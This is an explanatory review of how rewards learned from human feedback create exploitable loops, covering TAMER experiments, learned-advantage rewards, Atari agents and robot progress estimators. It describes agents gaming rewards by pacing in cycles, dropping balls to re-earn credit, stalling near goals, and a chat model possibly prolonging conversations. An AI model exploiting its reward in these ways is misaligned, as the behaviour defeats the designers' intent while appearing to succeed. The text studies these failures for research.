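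A surplus of praise has the same effect as the unknown constant in a reward fitted to comparisons, except that here the trainers set the constant themselves, and they set it above zero. It raises the sum of every cycle, including cycles that no trainer intended to reward. If a cycle gives an average of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, repeating it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which can easily exceed anything the trainer gives for reaching the goal. (The 2012 paper also has a value of about 50 in its text, but the sum printed in brackets beside it is mistakenly 100.)

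The first test used mountain car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Knox and Stone took the reward functions that TAMER had fitted to the feedback of 19 trainers and used them to train new agents with discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps. With γ = 1, all 19 reward functions led to the worst possible performance, in which the car did not reach the top within 400 steps. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did.

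The agents with γ = 1 did well at first but got worse as they kept learning. With all 19 functions, an agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted reward per attempt than one with γ = 0, so the agents had not failed to learn the reward. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the functions, and each was going in circles.

The 19 trainers had taught an agent that chose its actions using only the next reward, so they had good reason to praise every useful move immediately. They might have given different feedback to an agent that looked ahead, so in a second study people trained agents that already used the discount factor under test.

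That study used a grid with 30 squares and a shortest route of 19 moves. The researchers randomly assigned people to discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, and kept data from 42 people, with 7 to 10 per group. People pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, and training stopped after the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents succeeded. Compared with γ = 0, the difference in full success was highly significant for γ = 1, significant for γ = 0.9, and not significant for γ = 0.7.

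Trainers seem to have adapted to their agents. With γ = 0, every trainer gave mostly positive reward, while with γ = 0.99 or 1, most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. In every group, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than the agents that did. This pattern makes sense if the praise gave these agents an incentive to stay away from the goal, although one would normally expect trainers to punish failing agents more.

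After training, Knox and Stone searched the 42 fitted reward functions for cycles with a positive sum and found at least one in 35 of them. An agent that maximised any of these 35 functions with γ = 1 would never choose to finish. Even among trainers who gave mostly negative reward, half created positive cycles. In the seven functions without a positive cycle, the trainer's total reward was less than 0.63 times the total punishment.

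The count applies to fitted functions, and the fit slightly spreads the feedback for one square to its neighbours. Some of the 35 functions may therefore contain cycles that the trainer never rewarded. The dog experiments avoid this problem because the researchers added up people's actual answers.

### Reading praise as a comment on the action

If people use praise to communicate, an agent can treat it as information. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that takes a reward as a sign that its action was right in that state, and a punishment as a sign that it was wrong. In each state, this learner picks the action with the best feedback, without adding up rewards over time. If it gets 1 for each move right in the corridor and 0 for each move left, it goes right on every square and reaches the goal. An agent that adds up the same rewards with γ = 0.99 paces forever, even with a reward of 10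 at the goal.

The 2019 version of this learner works with probabilities. It starts with a probability P(π) for each policy π that the teacher might have in mind. After each piece of feedback it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(π | feedback so far) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

Here fᵢ is the feedback for action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π) is the probability that a teacher who wants policy π would give it. The learner then picks the action most likely to belong to the teacher's policy. Praising the same step a fifth time makes the learner slightly more certain that the step is right. The praise has no other effect, so it gives the learner no incentive to repeat the step.

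*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that people learn from one another in a similar way. In one of its examples, a toddler is trying to open a box. Her mother encourages her and then has to leave, but the child keeps trying and eventually succeeds. If she had wanted only the encouragement, she should have stopped once her mother left. Her persistence makes sense if she took the encouragement to mean that she was on the way to opening the box.

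This approach removes the problem of cycles, but it needs feedback throughout the path that distinguishes right moves from wrong ones. Suppose a teacher rewards the dog only for entering the house and punishes it only for entering the garden. A reward-maximising dog can learn the route from this, because it connects earlier moves to the later reward. A dog that reads feedback as a comment on single moves learns nothing about most of the path. The 17 people who rewarded every step on the path pose a different problem. If they praise steps towards the house and away from it equally, the dog cannot tell which direction is correct. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully explain these teachers, who may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

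The evidence about what people intend is also indirect. Cycles are to be expected if people mean each reward as a comment on an action, but they could also appear if people mean to set incentives and don't notice that the dog can repeat a loop to collect more reward. Ho and colleagues answer that teachers could easily have removed the cycle by no longer praising the dog along the path, yet most kept praising it even when it no longer needed the praise. This counts against deliberate incentives but not careless ones. An agent that adds up the feedback will find the cycle in either case, but the distinction matters to a designer who wants to treat each reward as a judgment of a single action.

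### Short-sighted agents

A second response keeps the human feedback as a reward but discounts the future heavily. With γ = 0, the agent behaves much as it does under the first response, picking the action that people approve of most in the current state. Knox and Stone found that earlier projects had done something like this without explaining why. Discount factors in reinforcement learning are rarely below 0.9, but the projects that learned from human reward had mostly used values between 0 and 0.9. One had used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value.

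Short-sighted learning is also simple, because the agent only has to predict the next reward, which is an ordinary problem of fitting a function to data. But the trainer has to guide every choice, since the agent learns which moves the trainer approves of and cannot learn what goal they serve. A far-sighted agent that knows how its moves change the state needs only a reward at the goal. It can then work out a route, possibly a better one than the trainer had in mind.

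### Tasks that continue after the goal

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone looked for a way to keep the agent taking future rewards into account. Reaching the goal ends an episode, so an agent that receives mostly praise misses further reward by finishing. They therefore made the task continuing: an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and counts the rewards of the next attempt as part of the same run.

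Suppose that in the corridor a move right earns 1, a move left earns 0, and arriving at the goal earns nothing extra. If the agent returns to square 0 after each arrival, walking to the goal repeatedly earns 1 on every move, while pacing back and forth earns 1 on every second move. Adding a constant to every reward raises both averages equally, so a trainer's overall generosity no longer changes which behaviour is best. A cycle can still be better than repeated trips to the goal if it earns more per step, for instance because the trainer gives especially high rewards on one part of the route.

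Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that this is equivalent to giving the absorbing state a value equal to the return the agent can expect from the start, instead of the usual zero. They also considered making all rewards negative, so that finishing always stops the punishment. That works only if every ending is a success. If the agent can also end the episode by crashing, it may crash as soon as possible.

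The continuing version of the 30-square grid removed most of the difference between discount factors. With data from 107 people, success was similar at all values below 1, and the share of agents that reached the goal five times was highest at γ = 0.99. Harsh trainers no longer had an advantage. With discount factors up to 0.9, agents that received a higher proportion of positive reward did better, as one would expect from praise. (The 2013 paper puts the share of trainers with cycles in the earlier study at 66.7%. That was actually the share who gave mostly positive reward, and 35 of 42 is 83.3%.)

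Knox and Stone then tested the successful agents by starting each one from ten different squares off the best route. Of the 19 agents with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When the usual route was blocked near the goal, 9 of these 19 agents found another way, compared with one of 14 agents with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9. The agents with γ = 0.99 had apparently learned something about where the goal was as well as which moves people liked. However, they may also have visited more of the ten starting squares during training, which would have made the first test easier.

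### Where the continuing task was not enough

The algorithm in these experiments updated the values of all 30 squares about 40 times between moves, so the agents nearly always had the best plan for the current reward function. Most tasks have far too many states for this. Common algorithms mainly update the values of states the agent has just visited or could soon reach.

Knox and Stone therefore repeated the continuing task with an algorithm that simulates possible runs from the agent's current position. With γ = 0.99 in both groups, agents that updated every square needed an average of 93 moves to first reach the goal, while agents with local updates needed 272. The local agents were also much less likely to reach the goal ten times before training stopped.

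The researchers suspect that positive feedback is again responsible. All value estimates start at zero. When people mostly give praise, the squares near the agent soon get positive values, while distant squares that the algorithm has not yet updated stay at zero. The agent therefore prefers the area it already knows, updates it more often and becomes even less likely to leave. Because the agent doesn't get near the goal, the trainer can't reward the moves that would bring it there. Starting with high estimates might make the agent explore, but if it explored too much, it would seem to the trainer to be ignoring feedback.

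With local updates, making the task continuing brought no clear improvement in overall success. In the continuing task, 4 of the 11 agents that had completed a perfect run later relapsed, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic task, but there were too few agents for the difference to be conclusive. The continuing version did help in mountain car, where the algorithm also updates locally, shortening the average attempt by about 153 steps with γ = 0.99. Performance was still especially poor for discount factors above 0.9. These agents learned from the same 19 reward functions as before, so the caveat about their trainers applies here too.

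The 2013 paper and the 2014 article also report an experiment on a version of the grid with a pit closer to the start than the goal is. In the continuing task, falling into the pit and reaching the goal both return the agent to the start, so only the trainer's feedback distinguishes them. Agents that updated every square again did better in the continuing task than in the episodic one. In the episodic task, agents with local updates did better than those that updated every square. Knox and Stone suggest that agents with local updates, being weaker planners, were less likely to discover the reward cycles, and that failing to maximise a bad reward helped them reach the goal. They recommend short-sighted learning for current applications, where local updates are probably unavoidable, and far-sighted learning in continuing tasks for research on more capable methods.

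## When a learned advantage is used as a reward

Short-sighted agents avoid reward cycles because they take the action with the best score in the current state and ignore what follows. A designer who has fitted a score to people's comparisons can have the agent use it this way, or can treat the score as a reward and train the agent to maximise its sum. Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the second case when judges compare segments by regret, as people in the delivery game roughly did.

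The fit then approximates the optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), and the agent trains on this approximation, Â, as if it were the reward. This mistake does almost no harm if Â is exact, but fairly small errors in Â can determine whether the agent ever finishes its task.

### Why the exact advantage is harmless

Take the task's own reward r and add the potential-based shaping term with V\* as the potential. A step from s to s′ now earns

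r(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

The first two terms average to Q\*(s, a) over the possible next states, so the whole expression averages to A\*(s, a). Training on the exact advantage therefore amounts to potential-based shaping of the true reward, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The condition on endings also holds, because V\* is zero in an absorbing state.

Knox and colleagues also give a more direct proof, which applies to any reward whose highest value in every state is zero. Such a reward is never positive, so neither the total reward around a cycle nor any return can be above zero. An agent that takes a zero-reward action in every state gets a return of zero, which is the best possible return from any state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Since the next state's value is zero, the agent only has to pick the action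 with the highest immediate reward.

This argument does not depend on the discount factor γ, so the same policies remain optimal whichever value below 1 the agent trains with. This matters because comparisons between single steps contain no information about the right discount factor.

The exception is when delay carries no penalty. With γ = 1, every square in the corridor before the goal has a value of 10, so every move, including a step back, has an advantage of zero. Pacing forever and walking to the goal then both return 0, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to finish. A small penalty per move, which most of the test environments of Knox and colleagues have, removes the problem.

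An agent with the exact advantage can already pick the best action in each state, so training on the advantage as a reward wastes computation and practice, though the training should be quick. In 100 random gridworlds, Knox and colleagues fitted Â to 100,000 noise-free artificial preferences and found that Q-learning was faster with Â than with the true reward. The comparison somewhat favours Â because the researchers had tuned the Q-learning settings on ten learned advantage functions.

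### How errors make a loop pay

In the corridor with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 10 at the goal, the optimal advantage is 0 for every move right and about −0.2 for every move left. Adding a constant c to Â at every step would not change how well it fits comparisons between segments of equal length. A move right and a move left would then add up to about 2c − 0.2, which is positive when c exceeds 0.1. Once c exceeds about 0.101, or roughly 1% of the goal reward, the agent does better by pacing back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

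A small positive constant c can give a positive sum only to loops with little regret per step. Once c exceeds the regret of the worst single step, every loop has a positive sum. A negative constant instead pushes the agent towards the nearest ending, whether success or failure.

Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned function to average zero, which gives the wrong constant if judges base their preferences on regret. The exact advantage is never positive, so its average over the data is below zero unless every recorded action was optimal. Raising that average to zero adds the data's mean regret to every step, so any loop with less regret per step than the data has a positive sum. Early in training, when an agent makes many serious mistakes, aimless pacing may easily have less regret than the data. Christiano and colleagues' agents were protected from this effect because their episodes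 did not end early.

The constant raises Â equally for all actions, so it doesn't affect an agent that takes the action with the highest Â in each state. Such an agent also tolerates some errors that differ from step to step. Suppose Â is exact in the corridor except that the move from square 1 to square 2 gets +0.1 instead of 0, and the move back gets −0.05 instead of −0.2. Moving right still has the higher score on both squares, so the first agent walks to the goal. An agent that adds up Â as reward gains 0.05 on each lap between the two squares. From square 1, pacing forever is worth about 2.5 to this agent and finishing is worth 0.1, so it never finishes.

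Errors can also hurt the agent that picks the highest score. Suppose that on square 1 moving left scores −0.05 and moving right scores −0.1, while the other values are exact. The agent that picks the highest score goes left, comes back from square 0 and goes left again, forever. The agent that adds up Â would lose 0.05 per lap, or about 2.5 in the long run, but only 0.1 by finishing, so it takes the −0.1 penalty once and walks to the goal.

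### Ninety small gridworlds

These examples suggest a rule that Knox and colleagues tested. If any loop has a positive sum of Â, an agent that maximises the sum of Â will keep going round the loop with the highest sum. If every loop has a negative sum, the agent will end the episode, because continuing would keep lowering its total. Maximising the sum of Â should therefore do worse than picking the action with the highest Â at each step when there is a positive loop and the task ought to end. It should do at least as well when there is a positive loop and the task ought to continue, or when all loops are negative and the task ought to end. The rule holds exactly for deterministic moves without discounting. With random moves, the highest long-run average reward replaces the highest loop sum.

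The test used 90 gridworlds, each three or five cells high and one or two cells wide. In 60 of them, every ordinary move gave a reward of −1 and the best policy eventually ended the episode. In the other 30, every ordinary move gave a reward of 1 and the best policy was to keep moving forever. A program that knew the true reward compared segments by regret, either without error or with random errors that followed the logistic formula. For each grid, the researchers varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two steps) and whether the program made errors, which gave 1,080 runs.

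The two ways of using Â performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which one did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal and the difference was small.

This strongly supports the rule, but Knox and colleagues arrived at the rule by analysing 90 small gridworlds of this kind, so the count comes from the environments that suggested the idea rather than from an independent test. In the 1,005 runs without a difference, the two agents did equally well, but they may both have done badly. The researchers also could not explain why the best loop is positive in some runs and negative in others. A designer can check the sign afterwards in a small environment, but cannot predict it from the data.

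Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Sparrow have mostly used the learned score in the safer way. They treat each reply as a separate task, although a conversation has many turns, and Knox and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. Ignoring later turns has no obvious justification if the score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, choosing the reply with the highest score is exactly right. The model also can't gain by repeating a loop of turns, because it never adds up scores across them. A developer who raised the discount factor to make a model plan over a whole conversation would have to deal with the unknown constant, which could lead the model to prolong the conversation or cut it short.

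### Fixing the zero point

The comparisons can determine the constant if some segments continue past the end of an episode. The designer gives the absorbing state a fixed reward of 0, and a segment whose episode ends early spends its remaining steps there. Suppose one segment in the corridor moves from square 2 to the goal and then spends two steps in the absorbing state, while another moves from square 0 to the goal in three steps. Both have zero regret, so a judge who goes by regret has no preference. With a constant c on ordinary moves, Â adds up to c for the first segment and 3c for the second, so the formula predicts a tie only if c is zero. A judge who goes by partial return would also see a tie, since both segments earn 10, so the method works whichever account is correct.

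Knox and colleagues tried it in 30 larger gridworlds, with segments of three steps. For comparison, they discarded any segment that ended before its last step and drew a new one. With the absorbing-state steps included, the highest value of Â in each state was closer to zero at every size of training set, and more data brought it closer still. Without them, agents that used Â as a reward performed poorly. Agents that picked the highest Â did about equally well either way. (The paper's table of predictions and two of its captions swap the two kinds of agent, but its text and the reasoning behind it agree with the results as given here.)

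The method fixes the constant only approximately, and it cannot remove errors that differ between states. The researchers warn that even with these steps, the learned function often makes an agent seek or avoid the end of an episode for no good reason.

A more forceful remedy is to shift the values in each state separately:

Â(s, a) − max over a′ of Â(s, a′)

The best action in every state now gets zero, so the proof for the exact advantage applies and the rewards around any loop sum to zero or less. In the 90 small gridworlds, the shift removed all difference between the two ways of using Â. The shift does not correct a wrong ranking of actions, so the agent still makes the same mistakes it would make by picking the action with the highest Â.

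Knox and colleagues nevertheless advise against it. The shift relies on the fitted function being an advantage, and it can do damage if judges went by partial return instead. Suppose the fit recovers the corridor's true reward, with 10 for the last move and 0 for all others. The shift changes nothing on squares 0 and 1, but on square 2 it lowers the reward for moving right from 10 to 0 and the reward for moving left from 0 to −10. Walking to the goal now returns 0, the same as pacing between squares 0 and 1, so finishing is no longer rewarded. A designer who is confident that judges go by regret doesn't need the shift either, because the agent can pick the action with the highest Â. Finding the maximum for the shift can also be hard when there are very many actions.

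The most common precaution is to make all episodes equally long, but this cancels the unknown constant only if the steps after the goal also receive it. If ordinary moves earn c too much, and an agent that reaches the goal early then waits in a state with a fixed reward of 0, the agent has the same incentive to delay as before. A fixed length also doesn't correct errors that differ between steps, so the agent that gained 0.05 per lap in the corridor would keep pacing until time ran out.

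Removing the endings can also change what the agent learns about the task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hid the end of each game from their agents, so play appeared to be one continuous episode. For most games, artificial judges applied a penalty where the game would have ended. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before it runs out of air, but the agents never learned to do so. The researchers explain that staying down gave the agents extra time to shoot enemies, which outweighed the small penalty for losing the game.

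### Loops in Atari games

The gridworld experiments used a table with a separate value for each action in each state. Agents that learn from pixels need neural networks. Most of the well-known examples of repetitive behaviour under a learned reward come from such agents playing Atari games in 2017 and 2018, but not all of these examples are reward cycles.

In the endless Pong volleys that Christiano and colleagues saw when they stopped collecting comparisons early, the ball and paddles return to earlier positions, so the behaviour is a loop. The researchers do not report the learned rewards along the loop, so it is unclear whether their sum was positive. It didn't need to be, because in an episode without an end, the agent will prefer the volley if it earns more per step than the alternatives. An agent that has learned only to avoid losing points may not have learned a better option. Credit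 for progress played no part, because a program judged the comparisons.

Human judges produced a loop that is closer to the pattern of making and undoing progress. In some of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues had contractors compare clips of about 1.7 seconds. In Pong and in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The fitted reward therefore sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the game then restarts with an easy one to hit. Hitting the ball is a step towards scoring, dropping it undoes that step, and the restart lets the agent earn the credit again. The agent loses a ball each time, but that penalty was evidently too small. The researchers do not say how often agents did this.

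Ibarz and colleagues also describe "reward pits". In games that require a lot of exploration, the contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, perhaps to encourage this. The resulting reward trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. This sounds like a cycle driven by credit for progress, but the agent may instead have stayed near one rewarding spot. The paper does not describe the movements in enough detail to tell.

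Some failures under human feedback did not involve a loop. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores an underground maze full of traps, contractors marked clips down when the character died, although the game's own score has no penalty for dying. The agents became passive, which is a sensible response to a reward whose main penalty is for dying.

Loops can also form without a learned reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) cites experiments by Toromanoff and colleagues in which agents playing Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist kept repeating a poor route that gave a small reward each time. These are full reward cycles, but they are more like the CoastRunners boat than the contractors' Pong example, because the repeated reward did not come from anyone's judgement of progress.

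### Frozen rewards and continued feedback

The main experiments of Ibarz and colleagues covered nine Atari games and combined demonstrations by an expert player with up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them made by a program that knew the game's score. To test the learned rewards, the researchers took the reward network from the most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the original agent, whose reward had kept changing during training, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual score collapsed.

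The paper does not describe what the agents were doing in these three failures, so we can't tell whether they were reward cycles. The cause may be imprecise timing in the learned reward, which the researchers think agents can exploit in some games. The learned reward generally agreed well with the score over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. If the network gives some of the reward for a treasure to the steps just before the agent picks it up, an agent might enter a reward cycle in which it approaches the treasure, collects that part of the reward, retreats and approaches again. An agent could also exploit the imprecision by standing still in a place that merely looks promising.

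The timing of a learned reward can be imprecise even when the judge does not credit progress, because some anticipation may come from the fitting procedure. Christiano and colleagues found that their robots did slightly better with 1,400 artificial comparisons than with the true reward. They suggested that the fitting procedure gives positive rewards to any behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards. The artificial judge had added up only the rewards inside each clip. The contractors who served as human judges also had instructions to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they could see.

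Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards, and they conclude that continued feedback is an effective protection in Atari games. Once an agent begins to exploit a gap, clips of the new behaviour enter the comparisons, the judge rejects them, and the next fit lowers their reward. Performance sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained many errors, but it recovered.

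The protection depends on how quickly judges see the new behaviour. The contractors labelled clips about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million training steps, and the rate of labelling fell as training continued. Leike and colleagues add that a reward should be accurate for states the agent has never visited, so the agent can tell which are worth exploring and which to avoid. Feedback on the agent's current behaviour provides little information about those states. Leike and colleagues would like the agent to help decide when it needs feedback, for instance by tracking how uncertain the learned reward is.

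Continued feedback also works only if the judge dislikes what the agent does. The reward pits and dropped balls both arose while contractors were still giving feedback. A clip of an agent hitting an easy ball looks like good play, so in the next round of comparisons the judge can confirm the credit that made the loop worthwhile. The Atari evidence therefore supports continued feedback much more strongly as a remedy for mistakes in the fit than for reward cycles that follow from the judge's own preferences. Each experiment with human labels had only one run per setting, so this conclusion rests on few cases.

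### Why a good fit is not enough

In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, checking how well the learned reward predicted the judge's answers would have been a misleading test for these problems. Each tie in the data adds at least 0.69 to the loss, so the share of ties sets a floor for the average loss. For Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss during training stayed fairly close to that floor, yet agents exploited both rewards once the rewards were frozen. Enduro had the worst fit, with a loss more than four times the floor, but agents trained on its learned reward outplayed the human expert. The reward network could not tell apart clips whose scores differed by about a point, but it recognised important events such as crashes.

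Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) give a general explanation in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees a nearly optimal policy. But for any fixed error, however low, there are realistic distributions of training data under which a reward with that error can lead to a very bad policy. This happens because the error is averaged over the training data, while the trained agent chooses which steps to take and how often.

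Suppose that in the corridor, the move from square 2 back to square 1 makes up 1% of the data and Â gives it +0.05 instead of −0.2. If all other values are exact, the average error is only 0.0025. An agent that adds up Â at γ = 0.99 will still pace between the two squares forever, because each lap gains 0.05 and walking to the goal gains nothing. If the move made up 0.1% of the data, the average error would be ten times lower but the agent would behave the same, so no threshold for the average error is safe for every dataset.

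For a given set of data, a safe threshold for the average error does exist. If every possible move makes up at least 1% of the data and the average error is below 0.0005, no move can be off by more than 0.05, which is too little to make any loop in the corridor worthwhile. An Atari game has far too many situations for each to make up a fixed share of a few thousand clips, so the average error would have to be impossibly small.

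Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, partly to keep the model near situations that the training data cover. Fluri and colleagues show that this penalty does not remove the problem in general. A moderate penalty still lets the agent shift towards a step whose reward is too high, and the original behaviour may include poor choices that the penalty helps to preserve.

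## Progress estimates as rewards for robots

A robot rewarded only for pushing a plug into its socket may fail for a long time before its first success. Writing a more detailed reward by hand takes expert work for every new task. Researchers therefore train vision-language models to estimate from camera images how far a task has advanced. This estimate replaces the human judge described in the earlier sections.

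### Reading progress from images

The easiest way to label training data for progress is by elapsed time. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of completed tasks from 24 sources, including real robots, human hands and simulations. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. They then trained a vision-language model to predict the label from the frame and a description of the task. On new recordings, its estimates were off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.38 before this training. Some of the remaining error must come from the labels, because a robot that pauses halfway gets rising labels for identical images.

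*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tied the labels more closely to the task. People marked the frames where one sub-task ends and the next begins, and each sub-task received an equal share of the scale from 0 to 1, however long it took. The model sees the start, the goal and two moments in between, and predicts the change in progress between those two moments. If the task advanced, the change is given as a fraction of the distance still to go at the first moment, so a move from 0.4 to 0.7 is labelled 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the task slipped back, it is given as a fraction of the distance already covered, so a move from 0.7 to 0.4 is labelled −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43.

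Adding up these changes gives a running level that always stays between 0 and 1. Errors still carry over from each step to the next, so the researchers average the running level with two estimates made afresh at each step, one measured from the start image and one from the goal image. They trained the model on 35 million examples from about 3,400 hours of video.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two related systems. Robometer combines time labels from expert demonstrations with predictions of success and comparisons between whole runs, so it can also learn from failed runs. ReWiND plays parts of demonstrations backwards to give the model examples of falling progress.

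### From an estimate to a reward

Wu and colleagues trained separate models for three kinds of reward. The first is the estimated level of progress, the second is 1 if the task looks finished, and the third is +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal than an earlier one and −1 if it is further away. The first kind rewards a robot for staying where it is as well as for advancing, as the comparison of progress scores showed.

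The third reward ignores the size of each change, so it can create a reward cycle even if the model never makes a mistake. If a robot lifts a cup over three comparisons and drops it before the fourth, the robot earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, even though the cup is back on the table. The same problem arises in any task where undoing the work is quicker than doing it.

The robots improved despite these weaknesses. Wu and colleagues started from a policy that imitated demonstrations and trained it further on simulated tasks that the reward models had not seen. All three rewards raised the average success rate, and the reward for the level raised it most. A policy that starts out competent and trains for a limited time may never discover a cycle that earns extra reward. The progress estimates also helped on four real-world tasks, but there they only set the weight of each recorded example in imitation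 learning, so a robot could gain nothing by repeating a loop.

### The semantic trap

Tan and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent with the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) leads it into a "semantic trap", in which it reaches a state with high estimated progress and stays there instead of finishing. The difference does deduct for lost progress in full, so it looks safer than rewarding either the level of progress or the sign of the change.

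Their argument starts from the discounted return. Write Φ₀, Φ₁, …, Φ_T for the progress levels during a run of T steps. The return is

G = (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(Φ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(Φ_T − Φ_{T−1})

Φ₁ appears once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of −γ, which leaves 1 − γ. Φ₂ is left with γ − γ², or γ(1 − γ), and so on. Only the last level appears once. Collecting the terms gives

G = (1 − γ)[Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ_{T−1}] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ_T − Φ₀

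The weights on Φ₁ to Φ_{T−1} add up to 1 − γᵀ⁻¹, and the last level has the remaining weight, γᵀ⁻¹. The return is therefore a weighted average of the levels visited, minus the starting level. In an endless run, the last term vanishes, leaving the formula from the comparison of progress scores.

A stalled agent earns nothing, since the difference between two equal levels is zero. Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent will stall at a high level to "accumulate rewards at each step", but this doesn't follow from the identity. When a run ends, the formula also gives the last level the same weight as if the agent had stayed there forever. An agent that holds at 0.9 has an average level of 0.9 and a return of 0. If it can finish with certainty, reaching Φ = 1, it gets 0.1, so finishing is better.

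Stalling earns more reward on average than trying to finish if finishing is risky enough. Suppose an attempt to finish takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.8, while a failed attempt ends the episode with Φ = 0. The attempt has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, compared with 0 for stalling. An extra reward for success makes the attempt the better choice if it is above 0.125, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. The table shows how a success reward of 1 and the discount-corrected form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ set to zero at the end, change the comparison.

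| Choice at a level of 0.9 | Plain difference | Plain difference plus success reward | Discount-corrected difference plus success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold forever | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Finish for certain | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Attempt with 80% chance of success | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Attempt with 20% chance of success | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The first and last columns differ only in the value of holding. With the plain difference, the finished state's level of 1 already acts as a success reward, but the robot can keep its 0.9 without finishing. The discount correction removes that 0.9 if the robot never finishes, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If the plain difference comes with a success reward of 1, holding is still better when the chance of success is below 45%, as it may well be early in training.

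Holding can also be better than finishing when the robot must lose progress before it can finish. If it has to put down a badly gripped plug and spend at least 29 steps at a progress level of 0.6, holding at 0.9 is slightly better with γ = 0.99, even though success is certain.

An inaccurate estimator can produce the same result without risk or detour. Suppose it gives 0.97 to a plug resting on the rim of the socket and only 0.95 to an inserted plug, perhaps because the gripper hides the socket. Finishing then reduces the robot's total reward by 0.02. An independent success reward above 0.02 would more than offset the loss.

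As a remedy, Tan and colleagues use the discount-corrected difference plus a success reward of 1. They give the success reward whenever the estimated progress reaches 0.95, so the same estimator also determines whether the task counts as finished. In the example, the plug on the rim would count as a success. Policy invariance preserves the best behaviour for that test, which may differ from the best behaviour for the task. They also offer an optional check that slows changes in the estimate when the measurements from the start and goal images disagree.

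On three real-world tasks, their full method succeeded in 85.0% of trials on average, compared with 41.3% without the policy-invariant shaping. They report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stopped. This is good evidence that the robot stalls, but weaker evidence that the missing discount factor is the cause. The main text describes the weaker version only as lacking policy-invariant shaping, so the comparison may involve more than one change to the reward. States whose progress was overestimated could also contribute to the stalling.

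The plain difference can work well in a less demanding task. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it in one of its control experiments, where a simulated robot had to open a drawer. The experiment measured progress exactly from the drawer's position and gave no separate reward for success. The success rate rose by 13.3 percentage points from 23.0%. But the robot made only 75 decisions per episode with γ = 0.999, so the missing discount could make little difference.

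### Gains in policy learning

Learned progress rewards have helped real robots. Tan and colleagues adapted their reward model to each new task with a single demonstration, and robots trained on it averaged 95.2% success on eight real-world tasks. Robots rewarded only for success averaged 68.0%, but they used a different learning algorithm, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In simulation, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%. The progress reward mainly sped up learning there, as robots needed 395 practice runs instead of 560 to reach 80% of the final success rate.

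Nie and colleagues compared several reward models, using the same learning method within each experiment. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, average success on three insertion tasks was 23.3% with a reward only for success and 37.8% with Robometer. On three other manipulation tasks, it was 66.7% and 81.7%. Nie and colleagues' own model reached 60.0% on the insertion tasks and 90.0% on the others. Robometer's results are more convincing because they come from researchers testing a competing method.

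The same researchers got less uniform results on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks. Robometer raised success from 26.8% to 40.9% in one group of ten tasks but lowered it from 66.4% to 56.4% in another. A detailed reward can therefore be worse than a sparse one within a fixed training budget.

### Success that hides a wrong action

A rising success rate does not show that the reward is sound. In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task. Their first policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

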